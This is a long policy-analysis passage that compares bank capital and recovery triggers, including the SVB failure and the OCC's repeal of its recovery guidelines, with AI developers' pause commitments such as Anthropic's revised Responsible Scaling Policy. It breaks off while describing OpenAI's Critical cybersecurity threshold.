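Contingent convertible bonds have a trigger set by contract rather than by law. They pay interest like other bonds, but if the bank's CET1 ratio falls below a preset level, they turn into shares or the bank writes them down and no longer owes some or all of the money. EU capital rules require a trigger of at least 5.125% for bonds that count as Additional Tier 1 capital, and some banks use 7%.

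Suppose that €1 billion of the example bank's debt consists of such bonds, with a 7% trigger. Losses reduce its CET1 capital to €3.4 billion, or 6.8% of its €50 billion of risk-weighted assets. The bonds convert into shares, so the bank owes €1 billion less and its capital rises to €4.4 billion, or 8.8%. An ordinary share sale would have taken two quarters and required willing buyers, whereas these investors agreed to the exchange when they bought the bonds. But they have already paid for the bonds, so the conversion brings in no new cash and does not directly help a bank facing a run.

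The terms also affect how people behave before a breach. Conversion gives bondholders part of the bank, which dilutes the existing shareholders' stake and gives them a reason to raise capital earlier. A write-down is better for shareholders, because the bondholders take the loss and the shareholders keep the whole bank. An automatic trigger works better if its consequences fall on the people who can prevent the breach.

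These triggers depend on a ratio that the bank reports, and they may respond too late. In March 2023 the Swiss regulator ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of such bonds, although the bank's last reported CET1 ratio was 14.1%, far above the preset triggers. The regulator relied on a separate clause about government support, so the automatic triggers played no role in the rescue. A Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the order was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

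### Why promises need rules, and where rules fail

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained the main argument for rules. In their example, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defenses there. People expect it to give in once the houses exist, so they build, and protecting the houses is then the government's best remaining choice. People will not believe a promise if they foresee that whoever made it will reconsider when keeping it becomes difficult.

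Bank supervisors face the same problem. In a hypothetical case, closing a weak bank today costs the insurance fund $1 billion. If the supervisor waits, there is a 50% chance that the bank recovers at no cost and a 50% chance that it fails later at a cost of $1.8 billion. The expected cost of waiting is $0.9 billion, so the supervisor waits. But owners who expect this take bigger risks. If strict closure leads to six weak banks and patience leads to ten, strict closure costs $6 billion and patience has an expected cost of $9 billion. Patience therefore costs 50% more, even though each decision to wait was reasonable.

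An AI developer that has promised to pause will face a similar calculation when a model crosses the threshold, because the losses from pausing will be immediate while the danger is still uncertain. A binding rule helps only if the developer cannot easily cancel it at that point.

The first objection to rules is that firms game them. Suppose the example bank's true CET1 ratio is 9.4%. By postponing a €50 million loss, it can report 9.5% and pay out €100 million more. In *Prompt Corrective Action*, Plosser (2010), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, warned that firms find ways around heavy-handed rules and move activities to where regulators cannot see them. He also considered discretion inadequate because regulators fall behind as markets change. He favored stronger market discipline.

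Rules can also make a downturn worse. One industry group told GAO that prompt corrective action forces banks to preserve capital when they should be drawing on it. Another complaint was that large banks are more likely than small ones to get government help or extra time. This is a serious weakness in a binding trigger, because the trigger may not bind the institutions whose collapse would do the most harm.

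Finally, nobody can write rules for every event. The OCC (2026) made this argument when it repealed its recovery guidelines. It called much of the documentation "conjectural" and said managers should be free to respond to the facts of a crisis as it unfolds. It estimated that the repeal would save about $20 million a year. When commenters objected that it had offered no data, the agency answered that it relied on its supervisory experience and expert judgment.

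The OCC's argument is more persuasive against prescribing a bank's response in advance than against having a limit. A bank cannot know beforehand which subsidiary it will be able to sell, but that doesn't justify letting it stay open with almost no capital. The repeal did not affect the OCC's duties under prompt corrective action, which Congress wrote into law.

### The cost of false alarms and missed alarms

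Whether to make a response automatic depends on how often the alarm is correct and how much harm each kind of mistake does. GAO describes this trade-off in general terms, and invented numbers can make it concrete.

Suppose 100 banks breach an early threshold, and 10 of them will fail unless they act. Acting costs €0.2 billion per bank and always prevents failure, while each failure costs €1 billion. Requiring all 100 to act would cost €20 billion in total, compared with €10 billion if none acted.

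If people decide instead, suppose they recognize 60% of the banks that are in danger and mistakenly act at 10% of the healthy ones. They then act at 6 failing banks and 9 healthy ones, which costs €3 billion, and miss 4 failures, which cost €4 billion. The total is €7 billion, so discretion is the cheapest policy.

At a late threshold, 80 of the 100 banks would fail. With the same quality of judgment, people act at 48 of these banks and at 2 healthy ones, which costs €10 billion. The 32 failures they miss cost another €32 billion, bringing the total to €42 billion.

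| Policy | Early threshold (10 of 100 would fail) | Late threshold (80 of 100 would fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank must act | €20 billion | €20 billion |
| People decide | €7 billion | €42 billion |
| No bank acts | €10 billion | €80 billion |

With these numbers, an automatic response becomes cheaper than discretion once more than 36% of the alarms are real.

The assumption that action always works is too optimistic for a late threshold, as the American record shows. If acting late only halves the cost of a failure, the automatic policy costs €60 billion, slightly less than the €66 billion under discretion, and most of the damage still happens.

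The cost of a missed alarm matters even more. If a failure cost €10 billion instead of €1 billion, and action still always worked, the automatic response would be cheaper once more than about 4.4% of alarms, or roughly one in 23, were real. This supports automatic triggers for catastrophic AI risks even when the signals are noisy. But the calculation doesn't account for how hard a company would try to get rid of a trigger that made it halt its work for 22 false alarms before a real one.

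### Early discretion and late compulsion

Banking combines the two approaches by placing them at different distances from failure. For the example bank, with the 7% bonds, the layers look like this:

| CET1 ratio | What happens | Who or what determines the response |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Amber warning | Management |
| 10.5% | The board must decide whether to act, and explain its decision | The board |
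| 9.5% | Payout limits begin, and the bank must submit a capital plan | A formula for the payouts; the supervisor approves the plan |
| 7% | Bonds convert into shares | The bond contract |
| 6% | The bank no longer meets its capital requirements | Public authorities |

The EBA deliberately places the board's decision before the payout limits, and the approaching limits give managers a reason to act while they can still choose how. An AI developer could do the same by setting one test score that requires a decision and a higher one that stops a release.

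EU rules are less strict than American ones for the weakest banks. EU authorities must judge whether a bank is failing or likely to fail, and they have no equivalent of the 90-day rule. A bank in the EU could therefore face automatic limits on its dividends while the authorities still had to decide whether it should stay open.

The layers also need to be far enough apart. If the example bank's CET1 ratio fell by two percentage points each quarter, it would drop from 10.5% to 9.5% in about six weeks. The board might still be looking for buyers for its new shares when the payout limits began.

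GAO recommended considering additional triggers that would force regulators to act earlier. Of 29 experts it surveyed, 23 wanted to modify prompt corrective action, and the most popular changes included adding measures of risk and raising the capital thresholds. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) later proposed a ratio based on nonperforming assets as an early warning. Earlier triggers would produce more false alarms, so the compulsory response should be one that a healthy bank could easily reverse, such as suspending dividends or slowing growth.

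## Whether recovery indicators have worked at banks

European supervisors have reviewed banks' recovery plans for more than a decade and have repeatedly found indicators that would trigger too late. They have published far less about what banks did after an indicator was triggered. The public record is therefore better evidence of how banks design their indicators than of whether those indicators save banks.

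### Late thresholds in the first plans

The EBA's *Comparative Report on Governance Arrangements and Recovery Indicators* (2016) examined plans that 26 banking groups from 12 EU countries submitted in 2015. Over half set the threshold for the CET1 ratio at or below the bank's own capital requirement, so the indicator would trigger only once the bank had reached or fallen below the legal minimum. Just under a third set the threshold above the requirement, by a little over two percentage points on average but by only 0.3 points in the smallest case. A bank losing 0.4 points a quarter, as the example bank does in a severe recession, would use up a 0.3-point margin in about ten weeks.

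This is partly because supervisors regularly revise each bank's requirement and could raise it after the bank had written its plan. But a few plans explicitly set the threshold at the legal minimum. Liquidity thresholds were often too low as well. Of the 16 plans that used the LCR as an indicator, almost 40% set the threshold no higher than the legal minimum, which was then 70%.

Many banks also treated only capital and liquidity measures as true indicators. They classed the others as "early warning signals", which could not start the escalation process. Fewer than a third of the plans included the growth of non-performing loans.

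One reason was the fear of false alarms. Some banks would not act until two or more indicators had crossed their thresholds, in some cases for two or three months or quarters in a row. If the example bank waited for a second quarterly reading below 10.5%, the money from its share sale would arrive a quarter late, when its true ratio had already fallen to 9.1%, inside the buffer.

About a third of the plans also did not identify the person or body that would decide what to do after a breach, and some said only that it was "highly probable" that the bank would set up a committee.

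These were early attempts, and some banks wrote them before their countries had put the directive into law. But when the EBA revised its guidelines in 2021, it still found that thresholds were often too close to the legal requirements, and that indicators often triggered too late or were not forward-looking.

One *Response to consultation on draft revised Guidelines on recovery plans indicators* disagreed, arguing that the EBA should judge a bank's whole dashboard, including its traffic-light warnings, instead of the last threshold alone. This is a fair point about banks with a full set of amber warnings, but only about half of the plans in the 2016 comparison included a full set.

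### The pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic was the first crisis to hit all these banks at once. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, described the results in *COVID-19 exposes weaknesses in banks’ recovery plans* (2021). In July 2020, forecasters expected the euro area economy to have shrunk by more than 12% in the second quarter, by far the largest decline in the EU's history. By the end of August, only 28% of the large banks had reported a breach of a macroeconomic indicator.

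The ECB concluded that macroeconomic and market-based indicators were too backward-looking. Official GDP figures come out weeks after a quarter ends, and a rating agency may wait for them before downgrading a bank. A bank that used forecasts would have been warned in the spring. Slow reporting may also explain part of the low figure, because banks did not yet have a two-day deadline for notifying supervisors.

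The recovery options were also weaker than the plans assumed. A bank that could neither issue new shares nor sell subsidiaries could restore 60% less capital on average. Raising half the liquidity banks expected to find would take six months instead of three. A liquidity threshold that allowed three months to raise that amount would therefore have triggered three months too late.

The pandemic tested whether recovery indicators would be triggered, but it gave little evidence of whether responding to them would save a bank. Governments supported borrowers and supervisors relaxed capital rules, so the wave of bank failures many people feared did not come.

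### Rehearsing a breach

A bank can find some faults in its procedures by rehearsing them in a "dry run" before a crisis. The EBA's *Report on Recovery Plans Dry Runs* (2026) used documents submitted in late 2024 to examine how 16 banking groups from ten countries rehearse their plans. Two-thirds had held at least one dry run, but none had tested every part of its plan in a single exercise.

Banks often rehearsed what happens after a breach, and this was one of the areas where they most often found something to fix. They typically changed the steps for involving senior managers and committees. Some banks discovered only in a rehearsal, nearly ten years after the first plans, that their escalation procedure needed work. Supervisors usually heard about the exercises afterwards, although some banks thought a realistic test had to include the supervisor.

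When a bank rehearsed its recovery plan only because its supervisor had asked, the exercise tended to end with a good result, no lessons and no follow-up. EU rules do not explicitly require these rehearsals, though they do require tests of resolution plans.

Such an exercise takes from an hour or two to a couple of days, after weeks or months of preparation. An AI developer could use one to find out whether a worrying test result would reach its chief executive, and whether anyone knows how to stop a training run.

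### Silicon Valley Bank's breached limits

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023. American recovery planning guidance did not apply to it, but its board had set risk limits and the bank ran its own liquidity stress tests, which both worked much like recovery indicators. The Federal Reserve examined what the bank did with them in a review published the following month.

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their cash. Deposit insurance did not cover most of this money, and SVB invested it mainly in long-term bonds. These bonds lose value when interest rates rise because new bonds pay more.

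Banks track this danger with economic value of equity (EVE), roughly the current value of what a bank owns minus the current value of what it owes. They limit how far EVE may fall if interest rates rise by a given amount. SVB had breached its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, more than five years before it failed.

The measure depends heavily on how long depositors will stay, which the bank has to estimate. Suppose a one-point rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the example bank's €100 billion of assets by 3%, or €3 billion. The bank would also gain, because it could keep paying its depositors the old, lower rate until they left. If they stay for two years on average, this gain is worth about 2% of the €94 billion of deposits, or €1.9 billion. EVE would then fall by €1.1 billion, or 19% of the bank's €6 billion of capital, breaching a 15% limit.

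Now suppose the bank changes its estimate to two and a half years, while its loans, bonds and depositors stay the same. The gain grows to about €2.35 billion, EVE falls by only 11%, and the breach disappears.

SVB responded to its breach in a similar way. In April 2022 it adopted what the Federal Reserve calls "counterintuitive" assumptions about the duration of its deposits, instead of reducing the risk. Rising rates give depositors a reason to leave sooner, since they can earn more elsewhere. Over the same period, it also removed hedges against higher rates.

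SVB made a breach disappear by changing how it was measured, without moving its limit. Rules about who may move a threshold, such as the EBA's, do not prevent this by themselves. An AI developer could do the same by changing how it tests a model or interprets the results. A rule against moving thresholds should therefore also cover the method of measurement.

SVB's risk committee knew about the breaches, but *Hear no EVE, see no EVE*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reports that there is no evidence the full board did. SVB had disclosed its EVE figures every quarter, but left them out of its annual filing for 2022. A Federal Reserve report on the last quarter of 2021 mentioned that the bank was over its EVE limits. Yet examiners kept rating its handling of interest rate risk as satisfactory, and issued no formal finding about it until November 2022.

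People stopped heeding this warning because the bank had exceeded its limits from time to time for years and still made good profits. In the first half of 2022, its managers expected higher rates to increase its interest income, though by October the bank was forecasting a fall. The managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* says that supervisors, too, thought strong financial results made up for weak risk management.

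The liquidity warnings came later but met a similar response. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own stress tests. It began arranging more funding it could draw on but had not finished by March 2023. It also switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid some of the shortfall. The bank and its supervisors called the shortfall "operational", although it violated a federal liquidity rule.

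The standard ratios looked healthy. SVB's parent company reported a CET1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, and the Federal Reserve gave it the top rating for capital. The ratio left out losses on bonds that the bank had not sold. Such losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity came to about $15 billion, almost as much as the company's $16 billion in equity.

The LCR requirement did not apply to SVB, but the Federal Reserve later calculated what the bank's ratio would have been under a reduced version of the requirement. From March 2022 to February 2023, the ratio stayed between 101.8% and 103.1%. SVB would never have breached a 101% threshold and would have breached a 105% threshold every month, so neither would have shown that the bank was getting weaker. This supports the EBA's view that capital and liquidity ratios are not enough.

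On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on 10 March, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual's depositors withdrew $19 billion over 16 days in 2008, so money left SVB more than 30 times as fast. Under the EBA timetable, a bank that breached an indicator on Thursday 9 March would have had until Monday 13 March to tell its supervisor, which was three days after SVB closed.

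Only the early warnings could have helped, and only if someone acted on them while the bank still looked healthy. Supervisors were slow to act. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and SVB failed before receiving it. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators.

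### The American repeal

The OCC's recovery planning guidelines originally covered national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 the agency raised the threshold to $250 billion because it thought the largest banks posed the greatest risk to the financial system and would benefit most from planning. In October 2024 it lowered the threshold to $100 billion and added a standard for testing the plans. In November 2025 it proposed abolishing the guidelines. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 April and took effect on 1 May.

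The last two changes are hard to reconcile. In 2024 the OCC said that banks above $100 billion were generally risky and complex enough for recovery planning to be "most beneficial". In 2026 it said that the guidelines did not materially improve risk management. It attributed the change to a new review of its supervision, meant to "restore balance" and focus on material financial risks.

The OCC argued that much of the documentation was speculative, that it distracted banks from financial risks, and that banks already watched for signs of stress without needing official triggers. Banks may still write recovery plans, but OCC examiners no longer ask for them.

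The agency estimated that the guidelines took each of 21 banks 32,017 hours, about a year's work for 16 full-time employees. It expected savings of $20 million a year, or just under $1 million per bank. If both figures cover the same work, the savings are only about $30 an hour, which seems too low for specialists at a large bank. At $150 an hour, the work would cost about $100 million a year.

Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of a large bank failure. The FDIC initially estimated that SVB's collapse would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion. Preventing one such loss every 200 years would have covered the cost of the guidelines at $100 million a year, or one every 1,000 years at $20 million a year. This doesn't show that the guidelines would have prevented any failure.

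The OCC received eight comments on its proposed repeal, two of which supported it. Opponents argued that a bank without a plan might panic and make decisions that destroy value, and that planning teaches each part of a bank its role in a crisis. Two commenters objected to the lack of data, and one of them wanted evidence of how the repeal would affect supervision and whether it would weaken related safeguards, such as resolution planning. The OCC replied by citing its supervisory experience, which is evidence because its examiners had read these plans for years. But the agency gave no figures on how often banks breached a trigger or used a plan, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

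Several commenters cited the bank failures of 2023 as a reason to keep or strengthen the guidelines. They did not name the banks, but the OCC assumed they meant SVB, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. The OCC supervised none of the three. The Federal Reserve was SVB's primary federal supervisor, and the FDIC was Signature's, according to MPA's *Fed calls for shakeup of banking rules after SVB failure*. The FDIC also supervised First Republic. All three had less than $250 billion in assets, so the guidelines would not have covered them in 2023 even if they had been national banks.

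These failures therefore cannot show that the guidelines failed, and they only weakly support the argument that similar guidelines would have helped. At SVB, a recovery plan would have required someone to report a breach to senior management or the board, which might have mattered, given how little the board seems to have known. But supervisors would have learned little from it about the EVE breach, which they had already noticed.

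The OCC did not use this argument in its reply. It said instead that when it extended the guidelines in 2024, it had not relied on any observation that banks used their recovery plans during the turmoil of 2023. The OCC was describing its own reasoning, so its reply does not establish that no bank used its plan.

### Successes that nobody sees

When a bank breaches a threshold, raises capital and recovers, the public usually learns only that it issued new shares. Recovery plans are confidential, and announcing a breach might frighten depositors into the run the bank was trying to avoid. Failures are much better documented, because investigators publish hundreds of pages about the warnings the bank ignored.

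Official statistics do not show how many banks crossed a threshold and recovered. The ECB said in 2017 that it received around 110 recovery plans a year. In its annual report on supervision in 2025, it said that it had not judged any large bank to be failing or likely to fail, and that national supervisors had sent it 11 notifications about deteriorating smaller banks.

Failures alone do not show whether indicators save most endangered banks or none. Suppose 100 banks breach a threshold, 20 of them would fail without the warning, and the warning saves 15 of those 20. The public sees five failed banks that all had indicators. It would see the same thing if the warnings were useless but only five of the 100 banks were in real danger.

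Supervisors could use their confidential records to compare banks that fell slightly below a threshold with banks that stayed slightly above it. The two groups are about equally healthy, but only the banks below the threshold have to alert their boards and explain their decisions. If those banks later rebuilt their capital faster, the procedure itself probably helped. Supervisors could publish the comparison without naming any bank.

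The findings about late thresholds do not have this problem, because anyone with access to the plans can compare a threshold with the legal requirement. These findings are good evidence that firms allowed to choose their own thresholds often set them to trigger too late, whether from inexperience or self-interest. The SVB case shows that a preset limit can give years of warning without changing anything, though one failure cannot show how common this is. It remains unknown whether indicators usually prevent failures.

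AI developers have less reason than banks to keep breaches secret, since they have no depositors who might all withdraw their money overnight. They would have to withhold some technical details, but they could publish the date of each breach, what they decided and what happened next. After a few years, outsiders would have a record of breaches and their outcomes, which they lack for banks.

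## How AI developers have written and rewritten their pause commitments

AI developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare what a company promised in 2023 with what it promises now. Companies first promised to stop if their safeguards were not ready. Several later frameworks let the company's leaders decide at the time whether to stop, much as a bank's board decides what to do after an indicator is breached.

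### The if-then promises of 2023 and 2024

The first frameworks relied on if-then commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, the developer had to delay its work until certain safeguards were in place. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls developing the idea with METR in 2023. He hoped that companies would hurry to build safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards, and that lawmakers would later require what had worked. He did not consider a voluntary pause in AI development a core goal.

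Anthropic's September 2023 policy, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The indicator was a model's performance on tests of dangerous abilities. The threshold was the set of abilities that defined the next AI Safety Level, and the action was to stop scaling or delay release until the matching safeguards were ready.

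However, Anthropic had defined only the nearest levels in detail. It later explained that it had left level 4 and above largely undefined and hoped to fill them in once it knew more. For its most dangerous future models, it had therefore promised to wait for safeguards that nobody had specified.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The indicator is the risk that remains after safeguards, and the action covers both training and release. But each company chooses its own thresholds and assesses its own risk, and only half of the frameworks that METR compared covered halting both development and deployment.

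### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. GovAI found that the new version no longer implied the company would pause.

Anthropic also dropped or weakened other requirements. It stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models, and it turned protection against theft by the most capable states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It no longer promised to produce a detailed safety case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explanation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did.

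The old promise always allowed exceptions. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The October 2024 version widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and lobby the US government to regulate.

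The escape clause already covered a race with a careless rival, but GovAI points out that Anthropic's starting position has changed. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The change in Anthropic's policy matters most when nobody knows how careful its competitors are. Under the old policy, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if it had grounds to believe that a rival was reckless, and it had to admit publicly that it was doing so. Under the new one, it has to do more only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Developers know little about each other's internal safeguards, so Anthropic will often lack either kind of evidence. Under the old policy, that would have kept its safeguards in place,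 whereas under the new one it means Anthropic doesn't have to do more.

### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main public reason for the change was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

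Suppose, using invented numbers, that two careless developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If a more careful developer with a 1% risk also continues, the total rises to about 4.9%. Continuing is safer only if this developer's safety research, example or lobbying reduces the others' risk by enough to offset the risk it adds. Here, each rival's risk would have to fall by about a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%.

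Anthropic may well influence other developers' safety practices. Its policy led other companies to publish frameworks, and some adopted similar filters against biological weapons. But nobody has measured how much this lowered the risk, and a strong competitor may also make its rivals hurry. The argument that this influence justifies continuing development applies when the benefit is large, but the company that wants to continue also estimates the benefit.

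Karnofsky also rejects the idea that a pause by one company would persuade others to follow. He expects that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors, some of which would see an opportunity rather than a warning. GovAI is more hopeful, saying a pause could have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and spurred others to act.

OpenAI has since made a similar argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company therefore proposed that all leading developers prove their safeguards adequate before they pass a series of agreed thresholds. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would show that it had met the requirements.

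### The incentive not to declare a breach

The second reason, which is more worrying for anyone who wants automatic triggers, is that a commitment to pause can put pressure on the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewriting, says that as the company prepared for its higher thresholds, everyone knew that declaring a model above one could be extremely damaging, because the policy would then require a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he did not trust that to last.

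Suppose that declaring a breach forces an AI company into a six-month halt that costs it $10 billion. If the company keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that outsiders find out, which would cost it $5 billion in penalties and lost customers. The expected cost of keeping quiet is therefore $1 billion, a tenth of the cost of declaring the breach. If a declaration required only a $50 million safety report, it would cost a twentieth of what keeping quiet would.

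Anthropic solved this problem by no longer requiring a halt after an honest declaration. It could instead have penalized silence, or let someone else decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty in this example would have to reach $50 billion before the expected cost of silence matched the cost of the halt. An independent assessor would remove most of the problem without such a penalty, since the company could no longer avoid the halt by staying quiet. Karnofsky's account is therefore a good argument against letting a company judge its own breach when the consequences are severe, but it does not show that the consequences should be removed.

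The pressure is harder to resist because the evidence is ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but passing them did not prove that someone could use a model to make a weapon. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies ended.

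A pause trigger has to be set somewhere in this gray zone. If it applies as soon as a company can no longer rule out the danger, the company may have to stop for years without evidence that would convince its competitors or a government. If it requires proof, the harm may come first. Anthropic could act early on the biological threshold because a company can accept the burden of extra safeguards on weak evidence, but few companies would accept an open-ended halt on the same evidence.

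### What version 3.4 still promises

Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay, which depend on what its competitors do. The table shows the promises in the July 2026 version. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
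| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can strongly argue that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own highly capable models are at least as well protected |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
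| Any other case | "Strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer |

A model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not speed up AI research would trigger neither of the first two promises. GovAI also finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not maintain the safeguards it has promised unconditionally.

Even for highly capable models, the promises do not cover the most dangerous kind of race. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within a few months of each other, and Anthropic and one competitor are careful but the other is careless. The first promise would not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second would not apply because of the careless competitor. Anthropic would only have to consider pausing.

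Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not include the promise to consider a pause. After readers asked about it, Anthropic added the promise in April 2026 and explained on its policy updates page that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A company always has that freedom, so the addition shows Anthropic's attitude but does not create a trigger.

Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its judgment. Karnofsky expects little benefit or harm from these promises. He did not want a stricter version, such as a duty to pause unless rivals could be shown to be safe, because it might force the company into a costly halt that nobody thought useful.

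### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Many people had understood the original policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it committed the company in advance and could not be abandoned later. Mowshowitz also cites an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, responded to a complaint that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

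Hubinger now says that he was describing where the policy set its thresholds and had not claimed that they would never change. This is a fair reading of his words, but it shows how weak a commitment the thresholds were. A reader who wanted to know when Anthropic would stop needed to know both the threshold and how easily the company could change it.

The critics mostly do not want Anthropic to keep a bad promise just because it made one. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a threshold forced it to. He concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

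GovAI's researchers were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worried that the company would now release riskier models and that others would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

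Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave a misleading impression of how firmly the policy bound it, but argues that rigid promises are harder to get right than he had thought, and that a bad one can divert effort from more useful work. The policy had worked well when its goal was difficult but achievable. The requirement to protect models from misuse, for example, pushed researchers to develop better filters and busy teams across the company to cooperate. The requirements for the highest levels did not have this effect, because staff saw no way to meet them in time without stopping work, perhaps for years.

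He also objects that Anthropic could not change the policy whenever it liked, since he began pushing for this revision in February 2025 and it took a year. Internal process did slow the change, but nobody outside the company had to approve it. A bank that wants a lower threshold has to persuade its supervisor, even if its own managers agree.

Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and he has a private document describing them. He has not made them a commitment because they depend on things that are hard to define in advance, like the political climate and who would find the evidence persuasive. That is a good reason not to turn them into an automatic trigger, but a weaker reason to keep them private. A bank's recovery plan is also confidential, but the supervisor has a copy and can ask why the bank is not following it. Anthropic could give such a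 document to its trustees or an outside reviewer, who could then ask why Anthropic was not following it.

### Whether other frameworks oblige a halt

Developers revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version. It also shows whether crossing a threshold obliges the company to stop, and how the company could avoid stopping.

| Framework | Does a breach oblige a halt? | Ways around it |
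|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Only for highly capable models, and only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are well protected | Anthropic judges whether the conditions apply |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, at the "Critical" level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards | The company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
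| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No, but its response "may" include putting development or deployment on hold | Internal bodies choose the response |
| Meta, February 2025 | Yes, it stops development at its critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk | The threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely" enable the harm, and Meta's leaders decide |
| xAI, August 2025 | It sets limits for release, and would shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely | xAI judges whether the increase is unjustifiable |

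OpenAI and Meta made the firmest promises in these versions, but both took competitors into account. Meta's threshold covered only models that would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model would not cross it if another company's model already enabled the same attack, however dangerous Meta's model was. OpenAI said it would confirm that the risks had really changed before adjusting its promises, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment, much as Anthropic's old escape clause required.

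None of the five lets an outsider decide that a company must stop, or requires an outsider's permission to waive a halt. Under American banking law, by contrast, a regulator needs another agency's agreement to spare a critically undercapitalized bank.

Some developers now also have separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers its obligations under laws such as the EU's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic divides its documents in a similar way. A promise to pause may therefore be in a document that the company treats as voluntary, even where the law requires the company to follow its legal compliance document.

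### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

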